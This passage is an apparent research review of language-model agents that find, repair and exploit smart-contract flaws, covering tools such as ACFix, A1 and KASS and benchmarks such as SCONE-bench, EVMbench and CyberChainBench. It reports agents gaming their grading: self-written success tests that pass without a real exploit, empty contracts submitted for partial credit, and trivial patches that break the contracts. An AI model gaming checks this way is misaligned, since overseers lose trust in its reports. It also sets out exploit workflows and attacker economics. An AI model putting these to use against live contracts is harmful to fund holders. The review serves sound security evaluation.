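After the real deployment, the agent has to check who holds each role, since a script can stop halfway or contain a wrong address. It can query the contract to see whether a particular account has a particular role. Finding holders it doesn't know about is harder. OpenZeppelin's guide describes functions that list everyone with a role, but according to Recon's *OpenZeppelin Roles Scraper*, the manual for a lookup tool, this works only if the contract uses an optional extension. Otherwise the agent has to go through the contract's whole history of grants and revocations. OpenZeppelin's *Introducing Role Manager*, from March 2026, presents a web page where human operators can see this history, which an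 agent also needs, and change roles on deployed contracts.

The agent can also confirm that the governor is a timelock, that a multisig controls it, and that the multisig needs three of five signatures. But it can't confirm that five different people hold the keys, because the blockchain would look the same if one person held all five.

### ACFix and the repair of single flaws

No known study directly tests an agent setting permissions on a deployed contract. The closest evidence on smart contracts comes from repair tests. These are only a proxy, because someone has already found the faulty function and the model has to correct one row of the table, usually without considering which accounts hold the roles.

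An early and influential idea was to show the model what other developers do. *ACFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 2022 theft in which an attacker took two million dollars from GYMNetwork, a finance project, by depositing fake tokens through a function that anyone could call. The developers fixed this by letting only the project's own vault call the function, and the contract already had a modifier for this, "onlyBank". A more cautious repair using "onlyOwner" would have stopped the attacker but also blocked the vault.

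Zhang and colleagues gathered common practice from 344,251 Ethereum contracts to steer GPT-4 away from such repairs. They searched for OpenZeppelin's standard roles, modifiers whose names begin with "only", and statements that compare the caller with a stored address. This gave 810,344 role-function pairs, or 46,495 without duplicates. The 1,000 most common pairs made up about 82% of the total. The researchers sorted these by hand into 48 general pairs, such as a minter who may mint tokens, and added a 49th during the tests.

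For each flaw, ACFix first asked GPT-4 which parts of the contract already dealt with roles. It then cut the source down to the code connected with the faulty function and asked GPT-4 to choose a role-permission pair from a list, or propose a new one if none fitted. GPT-4 then wrote a patch, reusing the contract's own modifiers where it could. A second instance of GPT-4 reviewed the patch and could send it back up to three times.

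ACFix repaired 112 (95%) of the 118 real flaws in the test set, which included 60 from audit reports and 28 from a public collection of attacks. GPT-4 alone, given the code and a description of the flaw, repaired 62 (53%), and two older repair tools repaired 7 and 1. ACFix's repairs took an average of half a minute and cost about two cents each.

The 95% figure depends partly on the researchers' own judgement. They had the original developers' fix for only 20 cases. For some others, they could rerun the real attack against the repaired contract. For the rest, two researchers inspected the patch and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4's 53% probably overstates its ability, because in 17 of its successes the description of the flaw already named the right role.

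Most of GPT-4's failed patches were too strict. In 37 cases it locked out legitimate users with "onlyOwner". ACFix did this far less often, but overly strict patches were still its most common failure, with four cases. In three of them, GPT-4's first patch was correct, but the review led it to switch to a stricter role.

Common practice can also be wrong for a particular contract. The ACFix list assigns pausing to the contract's owner and gives a timelock as an example of a safeguard. In the vault, applying both would take the power to pause away from the guardian and delay any pause by two days.

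Two later tools find access control flaws but don't repair them. *Trace* (2025) works on projects that don't compile. A language model fills in the missing code around sensitive functions until the project compiles, and the tool then searches for four kinds of risky action that lack a check. *CKG-LLM* (2025) represents a contract as a graph of its parts, and a model translates a plain-language description of a flaw into a search of that graph. For both tools, someone must first define what a risky action or a flaw looks like.

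*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a repair outside blockchains that added a correct check but left the permission with the wrong users. DeepSeek-V4 Pro patched OpenEMR, a medical records system, so that a page of patient reports required a particular permission. But two user groups, front office and accounting, already had that permission, and a complete repair had to take it away from them. The model had seen only part of the source code and couldn't fully explore how the permissions worked. In another case, it wrote a new check that the vulnerable function never called. A vault could fail in the same two ways. Its code could correctly check for a role that the wrong account holds, or the AccessManager could have a rule for a function that lacks the "restricted" modifier.

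### Contracts that models write from scratch

A model that writes a whole contract has to decide where the checks go, which is closer to the vault's case. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts*, Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan (2026) had three models, all now old, write 1,033 contracts. They used 34 prompts, worded as a junior developer might put them and without security instructions, and kept the first answer each time. Slither gave at least one warning of low severity or higher for about 47% of GPT-4.1's contracts, 53% of Gemini-2.5's and over 75% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

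The access control warnings look very different by count and by length of code:

| Model | Contracts | Average lines | Access control warnings | Warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 354 | 33 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 364 | 59 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 315 | 222 | 70 | 1.00 |

Sonnet 4.5's contracts had seven times as many access control warnings as GPT-4.1's, but were nearly seven times as long. Do and colleagues describe the three models as almost level on access control, which is true of warnings per line but not of total warnings. Longer contracts presumably also have more functions that need protection.

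Slither's warnings can't show how often a model gave a power to the wrong account, because Slither has no information about who should have it. Often the prompt didn't include that information either. One prompt was for a contract to manage a list of addresses eligible for refunds, but it didn't specify who should be able to edit the list. A contract that let anybody add an address would technically have followed the instructions.

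*SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) started from fuller specifications, averaging about 120 words. A first agent extracted each function and the party authorised to call it, and other agents wrote, audited, repaired and scored the contract. GPT-4o-mini, an even older model, did all of these jobs for 9,000 contracts. The auditing agent found problems of medium or higher severity in 45.9% of the contracts before repair and 13.4% afterwards. The average number of problems per contract fell by 75% by the auditing agent's count, but by only 44%, from 6.4 to 3.6, by Slither's. Slither's count is the better guide, because GPT-4o-mini was auditing its own repairs.

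Goel and colleagues give no separate figure for access control mistakes. They checked that the contracts compiled but not how they behaved when run, and they leave tests with unauthorised callers to future work. Their generated contracts scored 82 out of 100, against 73 for the human experts' versions, which they attribute to the model following specifications literally. Following a specification literally helps with access control only if the specification includes who may call each function. The extraction agent had to identify an authorised party for every function, so it seems likely to guess when the specification doesn't include one.

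*Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Tian, 2026) provides 5,470 more contracts with written descriptions. It also provides a score that gives extra weight to features such as security modifiers, so a missing check should count for more than a differently named variable.

The best figures on errors in the permissions themselves come from ordinary software. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how well a language model could turn written rules into machine-readable policies in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong, some because they contained no rule blocking the action. Where a permission was meant to depend on ownership, 60% of the policies left out that condition, so a reference to "the assigned nurse" could become a rule that admitted every nurse. In the vault,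 a mistake like this might let any depositor withdraw everyone else's money.

These errors granted too much access, whereas GPT-4's repairs were mostly too strict. The difference in tasks may explain this. A model told that a function is dangerous may lock it, while a model translating a paragraph into a policy can easily drop a condition. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

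*Reparo* (2026) describes a way to catch such mistakes without a trusted policy to compare against. One model writes the policy from evidence in the project's files. A different model uses the same evidence to write sample requests, each with the expected answer (allow or deny), and the tool runs these against the policy. This can catch an error that only one of the models makes, but if the files are wrong or incomplete, both models may make the same error.

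### From a stated rule to a counterexample

Once somebody has stated a rule exactly, a tool can prove that a contract breaks it, even if the tool relies on a language model that makes mistakes. In *Neuroforger*, Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026) write each rule as a test with blanks for accounts, amounts, transactions, or whole contracts that an attacker might deploy. The model tries to fill in the blanks so that the contract breaks the rule, and the tool then runs the completed test. If the violation occurs, anyone can confirm it by rerunning the test, without trusting the model. If it doesn't, the model receives the error and can try again, up to three times.

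For the vault, the rule might be that nobody can replace the code except through the timelock. In the faulty version, the model would only have to fill in the guardian as the caller. The test would then replace the code, clearly showing the team that the rule can be broken.

Bartoletti and Lipparini tested the tool with GPT-5 on 110 combinations of a rule and a version of a simple bank contract. The contract broke the rule in 53 of them. The tool produced a working counterexample for 48 of these, and never produced one for a contract that obeyed the rule. It missed four violations, and the researchers left the remaining one out of the scoring because a counterexample would have needed 2^256 − 1 function calls. When the tool found no counterexample, it answered "true?", with a question mark because a failed search isn't a proof. Of these 61 answers, 57 were right. The whole experiment cost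 less than ten euros, but a person had to confirm that the model had filled each blank with the right kind of thing. The bank contract is also much simpler than a real lending contract.

One example suggests how hard it can be to state a rule. The rule is that when one user withdraws money from a bank contract, no other user's balance changes. This seems obviously true, and the Certora Prover, a verification tool that companies use, wrongly reported that it was. GPT-5 found an exception. The user who withdraws can be a contract that passes the money to a second contract, which deposits it in the same bank. This changes the second contract's balance and breaks the rule, but nobody loses anything. A person still has to decide whether to change the bank contract or the rule.

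A rule about access control can also be too weak. Suppose the rule is that only accounts with permission can replace the vault's code. If "permission" means whatever the contract checks for, the faulty vault satisfies the rule, because the guardian passes the check. The rule has to name the timelock, so it has to come from the team's table, not the code. Once the team has written the table, each of its 18 noes becomes a rule almost automatically.

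Other rules don't fit this method. Bartoletti and Lipparini could encode only 22 of their 27 rules. Two of the remaining five required that something always stay possible. A single example can't refute such a rule, because the tool would have to show that no sequence of actions could achieve the required outcome. "Somebody can always lift the pause" is a rule of this kind. If the deployment script gave the governor role to an address that nobody controls, the vault could still pass every test of forbidden calls, but the guardian's first pause would freeze the deposits permanently.

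## How an AI agent exploits a contract, and what it earns in tests

An agent can tell whether it has stolen from a vault by comparing its own balance before and after the attack, without the team's table of permissions. Researchers have therefore had agents attack private copies of real contracts and added up the simulated dollars they took. The totals have grown very fast, but most of the money comes from a few contracts with large balances.

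### Trying, failing and revising

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a language model six tools. These fetch the source code (including the code behind a proxy), look up the settings chosen at deployment, read the contract's stored values, strip out comments, run code on a copy of the blockchain, and convert any gains into the chain's main currency. The model reads the contract, guesses at a flaw and writes code to test the guess. If the code makes no profit, A1 returns a record of what each call did and any error messages, and the model revises its guess and tries again, up to five tries in total.

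The test covered 36 contracts from real incidents. One was a token whose developers had left the access check off the function that changes the owner. The model's first attempt failed, and the error showed that its account lacked a role. The second attempt fixed that, but the model couldn't sell the tokens it had created because no exchange had a market for them. On the third attempt, it exchanged them for ether through the project itself and made a profit of 2.36 ether.

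OpenAI's o3-pro, the best of the six models, produced a working exploit on the first try in 14% of its runs, within two tries in 38% and within five in 54%. On average across all six models, the second try raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points and the fifth raised it by 2.8.

An agent can revise its exploit only as well as the feedback allows. Ten of the contracts went unsolved by every model. On some of these, the model kept getting the same general error and submitting small variations on one idea. Others required a delay between two steps, which the test environment didn't easily allow. A1 did well on access control flaws and much worse on flaws in a token's accounting, where an exploit can depend on exact amounts and a particular order of calls.

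An exploit attempt can fail because the code is faulty or because the plan is wrong. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes KASS, a system that handles these two problems separately. One agent writes a plan of attack, another turns it into code, and a third runs the code. If the code fails, the third agent first tries to repair it without changing the plan. If it runs out of repairs, KASS sends the failure back to the planner, which must find a different approach.

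The researchers tried KASS on 104 contracts, most of them short, and told it where each flaw was and what type it was. They then switched off each kind of revision in turn:

| Model | Full system | No code repair | No new plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.2% | 22.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84.6% | 68.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% |

GPT-5.1 mostly had workable plans and faulty code. Gemini wrote cleaner code for weaker plans, so it gained more from planning again.

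With one plain request and no revision, GPT-5.1 solved 34% of the contracts. It refused 53 of the 104 requests and solved 35 (69%) of the 51 it attempted, so some of KASS's advantage over a plain request must come from fewer refusals.

### What a balance can measure

KASS also shows that when an agent writes its own test of success, the test can pass without a valid exploit. On 11 contracts with publicly catalogued flaws, it produced a valid exploit for nine, and in five of those the attacker became the contract's owner. In the other two, the test passed without ever calling the flawed function. One of these tests only set up balances and confirmed some arithmetic. Three of the researchers had to read the code and logs to catch this.

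The harness in SCONE-bench, the test that Xiao and colleagues built, checks a balance, and that check is much harder to pass by accident. A1 also requires the agent to finish with at least as much of every currency as it started with, so the agent can't pass by trading one of its own holdings for another.

In practice, the rule is slightly less strict than it sounds. A1 exploited 26 of its 36 contracts at least once, but five of those exploits earned almost nothing. Gervais and Zhou counted those five after confirming by hand that they were related to the right flaw.

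Smart contracts pay out without human approval, which makes these attacks easy to score but also leaves the contracts easy to rob. The security writer Bruce Schneier has long thought smart contracts a bad idea for this reason. When he introduced the SCONE-bench results in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), he remarked that a human process is itself a security feature.

Checking an agent's balance reveals only the flaws that a stranger can profit from, so an agent attacking from an unrelated account would miss the guardian's power to replace the vault's code. It would also have no reason to report a flaw that lets anyone freeze the deposits forever, since freezing them earns nothing. Both research teams also excluded thefts that depended on stolen keys, so their tests don't cover cases like Zoth.

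### SCONE-bench and the problem of memory

SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Xiao and colleagues took them from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Much of this had been public for years. DefiHackLabs publishes working attack scripts, and security firms write up the larger thefts in detail. A model trained on this material might remember the answer, so its result would be weak evidence of how it would do on a contract that nobody had exploited yet.

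Gervais and Zhou tested whether the models remembered known flaws by deleting every function from eight contracts that A1 had solved on the first try, then asking the models to name the flaw. In most cases they couldn't, and Gervais and Zhou conclude that memorisation was limited to a few well-known cases. One of those was Uranium, a trading project that lost its funds in April 2021, where three of the six models confidently named the flaw. Uranium supplied $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million total, or 92%, so memorisation may have affected most of that money even if it affected few of the exploits. The five contracts A1 exploited that dated from after o3-pro's knowledge cutoff were worth about $120,000 altogether.

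The 34 contracts that attackers exploited after 1 March 2025 are the more informative part of SCONE-bench, because nearly all the models have knowledge cutoffs no later than that date. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. The success rate is about the same as on the whole set, which suggests that the models weren't relying mainly on memory, unless the later contracts happened to be easier. These contracts make up 8% of the set but account for less than 1% of the $550.1 million, because they held less money.

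The choice of cutoff date changes the results for Opus 4.5. Gizmodo reported them with a March 2025 cutoff, under which the model exploited half of the 34 contracts, for about $4.5 million. Xiao and colleagues' page now uses June 2025, which leaves 20 contracts. The model exploited 13 of those, for $3.7 million. The change lowered its total by almost a fifth and raised its success rate from 50% to 65%.

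Every contract in SCONE-bench has a flaw that somebody has already exploited, so the results can't show how often an agent would find a flaw in an arbitrary contract on the blockchain, or whether it would earn more than the search cost.

### A scan that made $218

Xiao and colleagues ran agents on contracts with no known flaws. Of the roughly 23,500 recently traded Binance Smart Chain tokens with verified source code, they kept the 2,849 that had at least $1,000 available to trade against. On 3 October 2025, GPT-5 tried once to exploit each one, at an average cost of $1.22, or $3,476 in all.

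GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws. One was the empty beneficiary field in the token-launching contract. The other was in a function meant only to estimate a holder's rewards. The developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only, so each call gave the caller extra tokens. Together the exploits earned $3,694 in simulation. Sonnet 4.5 found the same flaws but cost more to run.

The profit was therefore $3,694 − $3,476 = $218, or $109 per flaw. A margin this thin depends heavily on the assumptions. The rewards flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the scan, but Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to trade against. The table shows how the result would change with a richer contract, with cheaper scanning, or with one less success:

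| Case | Cost | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As run | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 |
| Costs halve | $1,738 | $3,694 | $1,956 |
| Rewards flaw at its June value | $3,476 | about $20,200 | about $16,700 |
| June value and half the cost | $1,738 | about $20,200 | about $18,500 |
| Agent misses the rewards flaw | $3,476 | about $1,200 | about −$2,300 |

Halving the costs multiplies the profit by nine, and one richer contract multiplies it by more than 75. But with only two successes, the profit also depends heavily on luck. If scans like this one find two flaws on average, and the number varies at random, about 14% would find none and 27% just one. Since each flaw earns $1,847 on average, all of those scans would lose money.

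Scanning will probably get cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. But that figure covers only successes, and almost all of the scan's cost came from contracts where GPT-5 found nothing. An attacker could save more by first screening out unpromising contracts, for instance by comparing their bytecode with that of contracts known to be flawed.

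The $3,476 covers only the model's computing, not the researchers' time or the considerable risk that somebody else acts on a flaw first. A real attacker soon used the beneficiary flaw. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from the rewards flaw and returned it to its owners while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging their own rescue.

### When attackers and defenders break even

Gervais and Zhou worked out what such a race does to the economics. Suppose an attacker and a defender both scan every new contract with the same tool, at a cost of c per scan. A fraction ρ of contracts have an exploitable flaw worth V, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. The attacker takes the whole of V, while the defender reports the flaw and receives a bounty, a fraction b of V. Their average profits per scan are

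attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

The attacker breaks even when V = 2c/ρ and the defender when V = 2c/(bρ). With c = $3, ρ = 0.1% and b = 10%, the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the defender at $60,000. A flaw worth $100,000 would pay for about 33,000 more scans by the attacker but only 3,300 by the defender, so the attacker can afford to search far more widely.

The dollar figures are low for two reasons. The formula assumes that a scan always finds an existing flaw, but o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of its runs, which were on contracts with known flaws. Correcting for this alone raises the break-even points to about $11,000 and $111,000. o3-pro's runs also cost $3.59 on average, more than the $3 in the formula. Neither correction changes the tenfold gap, which comes entirely from the size of the bounty.

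The formula also shows that one equally good rival would turn the profit from Xiao and colleagues' scan into a loss. GPT-5 found a flaw in about one of every 1,425 contracts, and each contract cost $1.22 to scan. With no rivals, it would break even if the average flaw was worth $1,738, and the actual average was $1,847. One equally good rival would double the break-even point to $3,476, about $1,600 more than the average flaw was worth.

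The "defender" in this model is an outsider working for bounties. A contract's own developers stand to lose all of V, and they can scan before they deploy, when there is nobody to race against. Their average gain from a scan is ρV − c, so they break even at $3,000, half the attacker's figure. They also need to scan only their own contract, whereas the attacker has to scan about a thousand to find one with a flaw. For a team about to put $1 million into a new vault, a $3 scan that removes a 0.1% risk of losing it all is worth about $1,000. This assumes that the scan finds the flaw and the team can repair it, but agents have been worse at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them.

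Speed matters when a defender analyzes a contract that is already deployed. Gervais and Zhou could date the origin of the flaw in 19 of their incidents, and about half of those flaws had been open for more than 24 days before the theft. Their summary puts the chance of success at 86–89% if the analysis starts immediately and 6–21% after a week's delay. These ranges aren't comparable, because the higher one covers only whether the run finishes before the theft, while the lower one also counts whether the model finds an exploit at all. When both are counted, a week's delay cuts o3-pro's chance from 46.5% to 21.0%. That loss of more than half is still serious, but much smaller than the drop in the summary.

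### The May 2026 update

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports new SCONE-bench results for Anthropic's models. The tests used 12 exploits that became public after 1 January 2026, later than any of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million.

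Xiao and colleagues found that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the year to late 2025, based on the models' release dates. Cheng and colleagues put that doubling time at 1.1 months, and found that revenue from the models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months.

This rate can't last long. If $35 million kept doubling every 0.7 months, it would pass $100 billion, roughly what all open-source contracts hold, in about eight months. Growth on these 12 contracts has to stop even sooner, because Mythos Preview has already exploited every one and a better model could earn more only by taking more from each.

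A perfect score on 12 contracts leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model that could exploit 78% of such contracts would still exploit all 12 about one time in twenty.

### Counting dollars or counting contracts

Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure exploits in dollars rather than success rates because attackers care about money, and because two agents can exploit the same contract for very different amounts. On a token called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus targeted every trading pool that held the token instead of just one. A success rate would score them equally, so the dollar figure is better for estimating how much harm an agent could do.

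The dollar total is a much worse measure of skill than the success rate. FPC accounts for about 95% of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million. Without it, the model's total would fall to about $200,000, while its success rate would barely change, from 13 out of 20 to 12 out of 19. Across all the models, two contracts make up 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 average about $22,000 each.

The difficulty of exploiting a contract has little to do with how much money it yields. Xiao and colleagues compared the size and complexity of 48 contracts with the amount that real attackers took, and found almost no relationship. The amount depended on how much money the contract held at the time. A model's total can therefore jump because it exploited one simple contract that held a lot of money, while a harder contract that held little adds almost nothing.

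In the year to late 2025, the best success rate on the later contracts rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold, while revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold. Revenue grew faster than the success rate because the takings per exploit also grew. Some of that growth came from skill, as with Opus 4.5 on FPC, and some from which contracts the newer models happened to solve. A doubling time fitted to revenue can't separate these two causes.

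Mythos Preview's lead has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues trace the $15 million gap largely to two contracts, Truebit and Makina. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit, and no other model exploited Makina. Mythos Preview could therefore do things the others couldn't, but if those two contracts had held different balances, the same skill might have put it $1 million or $100 million ahead.

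Other tests with real incidents have given very different results. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents made 110 attempts on 22 incidents and produced no profitable exploit. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent took $57.4 million over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

The May figures might be the latest for SCONE-bench. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports four tests of hacking ability, including the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, but not SCONE-bench. Newer models have probably kept their predecessors' ability to exploit contracts, but a set of 12 contracts that one model has already solved would be a poor measure of any improvement.

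## Finding, fixing and exploiting contract flaws compared

An agent that empties a copy of a contract can do an attacker's job, but the contract's owners need one that can find and fix the flaw, preferably before they deploy the code. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released on 18 February 2026, scores agents on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws. The agents tested exploited a much larger share of flaws than they fixed. A later test built on real thefts showed a similar gap, though apparently for different reasons.

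### How EVMbench grades each job

At launch, EVMbench contained 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. A few came from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments.

In "detect" mode, the agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report. GPT-5 then checks whether the report identifies each flaw on the human auditors' list. The score is the share of listed flaws found, so reporting flaws that don't exist doesn't lower it.

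In "patch" mode, the agent edits the code. The project's original tests must still pass, and a prepared exploit must stop working.

In "exploit" mode, the agent attacks contracts on a local test chain. The grader replays the agent's transactions and checks where the money went. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* describes a filter that blocks commands available only on test chains, since an agent could otherwise use them to change the chain's records directly.

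At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores for patching, 41.5%, and exploitation, 72.2%. GPT-5, about six months older, scored 31.9% on exploitation. Yukseloglu (2026) writes in *EVMbench*, Paradigm's launch post, that the best models exploited less than 20% when the project began.

These percentages cover different sets of flaws. According to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, agents had to find all 120 flaws, but the patch score covers only 45 and the exploit score 24. Chance matters a good deal with so few flaws. If an agent could exploit 60% of such flaws in the long run, its score on a random 24 would typically be off by about ten percentage points.

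An independent rerun suggests that the 72.2% exploit score was somewhat high. For *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, researchers from Zhejiang University and the audit firm BlockSec tested 26 combinations of model, harness and settings on the same flaws. The best detection score, 47.5%, was close to the original. But the best exploit score was 61.1%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. GPT-5.2 did best with the least reasoning (37.5%) and worst with a medium amount (16.7%), but most of the scores come from a single run, so this looks more like luck than a real effect.

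### OpenZeppelin's objection and the revised scores

OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of the dataset on 2 March. Its researchers looked only at audits dated after August 2025, which models were least likely to have seen in training. They concluded that at least four flaws rated high severity in EVMbench could not be exploited. All four were in Tempo's code.

One supposed flaw let a trader cancel an order twice and collect two refunds. But the first cancellation erases the owner's name from the order, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without a named owner. Another relied on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping around to a huge number, but Solidity has automatically aborted such transactions since version 0.8, and the contract used a later version. A third involved reusing a signed payment voucher on a different Tempo network, although the signature covers the network's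 identity. The last was a re-entrancy attack, but each nested withdrawal reduced the attacker's balance, so they could never take out more than they owned.

According to Paradigm's post, each task had an "answer key" meant to confirm that it could be solved. OpenAI also checked that the flaws in patch mode were exploitable. Neither check necessarily covers a flaw used only in detect mode, where the answer key could be just the text of an auditor's report.

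Four bad items in 120 would change the detection scores only slightly. Opus 4.6 found about 55 flaws. Removing four it had missed would raise its score from 45.6% to 47.2%, and removing four it had been credited with finding would lower it to 43.7%. It led by ten points in the independent rerun, so it would have stayed first. Many of the other agents were within a point or two of each other, so their order could have changed.

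OpenAI's page now gives a total of 117 flaws, with exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5. It doesn't explain the change, and no known statement links it to OpenZeppelin's review. The timing is consistent with a link, since the review still counts 120 flaws and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, finished later that month, mentions two versions of the EVMbench paper with slightly different figures. However, the total fell by three, although OpenZeppelin challenged four flaws.

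The exploit scores offer another clue. Each of the 24 flaws was worth one point, with partial credit, and the new percentages are exactly what would result from removing one flaw:

| Model | Launch | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17⅓ of 24 = 72.2% | 16⅓ of 23 = 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 7⅔ of 24 = 31.9% | 7⅔ of 23 = 33.3% |

If this reading is right, neither model's ability changed. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by a full point while GPT-5's stayed the same, so GPT-5.3-Codex had apparently been credited with exploiting the dropped flaw. That would be odd for a flaw that nobody can exploit, unless the agent reached the money another way or the grader was wrong. OpenZeppelin's review may well have prompted the revision, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

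OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI tools, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. Its broader complaint, that models may have memorized the answers, applies to far more than four flaws, so removing three does not resolve it. About 36 of the 40 audited projects date from before August 2025, and their audit reports are public.

### CyberChainBench and real thefts

CyberChainBench, which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from thefts instead of audit findings. It covers 541 incidents on nine blockchains, all from DefiHackLabs, the same public collection behind SCONE-bench. It scores the same three jobs as EVMbench but sets them differently:

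| | EVMbench | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test chain | New and nearly empty | Copy of the real chain before the theft |
| To detect a flaw | Describe it in a report | Name the faulty function and the type of flaw |
| Help with exploiting | None | Function and type of flaw |
| Help with patching | None | The same, plus the real attack transactions |
| Normal use after a patch | Project's own tests must pass | Past legitimate transactions must still work |
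| Best detection score | 45.6% | 37.5% |
| Best exploit score | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Best patch score | 41.5% | 23.4% |

The EVMbench scores in the table are from launch, without hints. On CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 had the top scores for detection and exploitation. Huang and colleagues also call its 23.4% the best for patching, although one of their tables lists 24.5% for the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 took its $57.4 million in the exploit test, which covered 200 contracts and required only $478 of computing. The dollar total is again a poor measure of skill. GPT-5.4 took only $25.3 million, although its exploit score was almost identical (43.3%, against 43.7% for GPT-5.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million for about $74 in computing costs.

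CyberChainBench's exploit scores are lower even though the agents know which function is faulty. This is partly because exploits on its test chain have to work with the real contract's balances, the trading pools as they were at the time and any other contracts involved, whereas EVMbench sometimes substitutes simplified contracts. Agents also have a 30-minute limit, and for about a fifth of CyberChainBench's 541 contracts they have to work from a reconstruction of the bytecode because there is no published source.

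The scoring is also demanding. It divides the agent's profit by the real attacker's and caps the result at 1, so an agent that makes half as much gets half a point. An earlier version gave partial credit for any code that compiled, and some agents submitted empty contracts to collect it.

No experiment has separated these causes, and some of the gap may not need explaining. In the independent rerun of EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did on CyberChainBench.

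Results also depend on how much help the agent gets. Opus 4.6 scored 37.4% on CyberChainBench's exploit test, but in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* it failed on all 22 recent incidents, even with six hours for each. Both tests ran on copies of real chains, but in the second the agent had to find the flaw itself. Agents in that test often spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions. The lack of hints can't fully explain the failures, though, because agents in SCONE-bench had none either and did much better. They had eight attempts per contract and a ready-made tool for finding trades.

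Remembering incidents from training seems to help models detect flaws more than exploit them. Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on incidents before 2025 to 20.9% on later ones, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues treat the 86 newer incidents as later than every model's knowledge cutoff. But OpenZeppelin gives cutoffs of May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, both of which Huang and colleagues tested. Some models may therefore have seen some of the newer incidents in training, so the comparison could understate the effect of memory.

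### Why agents fix fewer flaws than they exploit

An exploit needs only one working sequence of calls, but a fix has to stop the attack and its variations without disrupting legitimate use of the contract. Suppose a mistake lets anyone set the vault's fee. An agent could stop this by disabling the function, but then the governor couldn't set the fee either.

Huang and colleagues recorded separately whether each patch blocked the theft and whether it also preserved normal use. Converted from percentages into counts, the results for the 94 contracts in the patch test are:

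| Model | Theft not blocked | Theft blocked, normal use broken | Both requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 23 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 50 | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 33 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 92 | 1 |

Gemini's patches blocked nearly every theft but also broke nearly every contract. Huang and colleagues attribute this to trivial patches, having already seen agents make a function reject every call. The instructions may have encouraged such patches by offering "partial credit" for any that blocked the attack but broke normal use, although these actually earned nothing.

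The need to preserve normal use therefore explains almost all of Gemini's failures but only about a third of GPT-5.5's. In the other two-thirds, GPT-5.5 didn't stop the theft, even though it was given the function, the type of flaw and the real attacker's transactions. Gemini's results suggest that a crude patch would have stopped nearly all of these thefts. GPT-5.5 presumably tried to make proper repairs and either got them wrong or ran out of time. It also had to submit the whole source file, not just the changed lines, and the new code had to work with the contract's existing data.

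In detect mode, OpenAI saw some agents stop after finding one flaw. The same tendency could lower EVMbench's patch scores, because an agent can't repair a flaw it hasn't found. In the independent rerun, Opus 4.6 found at least one flaw in 30 of the 40 projects but only 57 flaws in total, fewer than two for each of those 30. The projects contained three on average. Opus 4.6 may have stopped early, or it may have kept looking and the remaining flaws were too hard to find.

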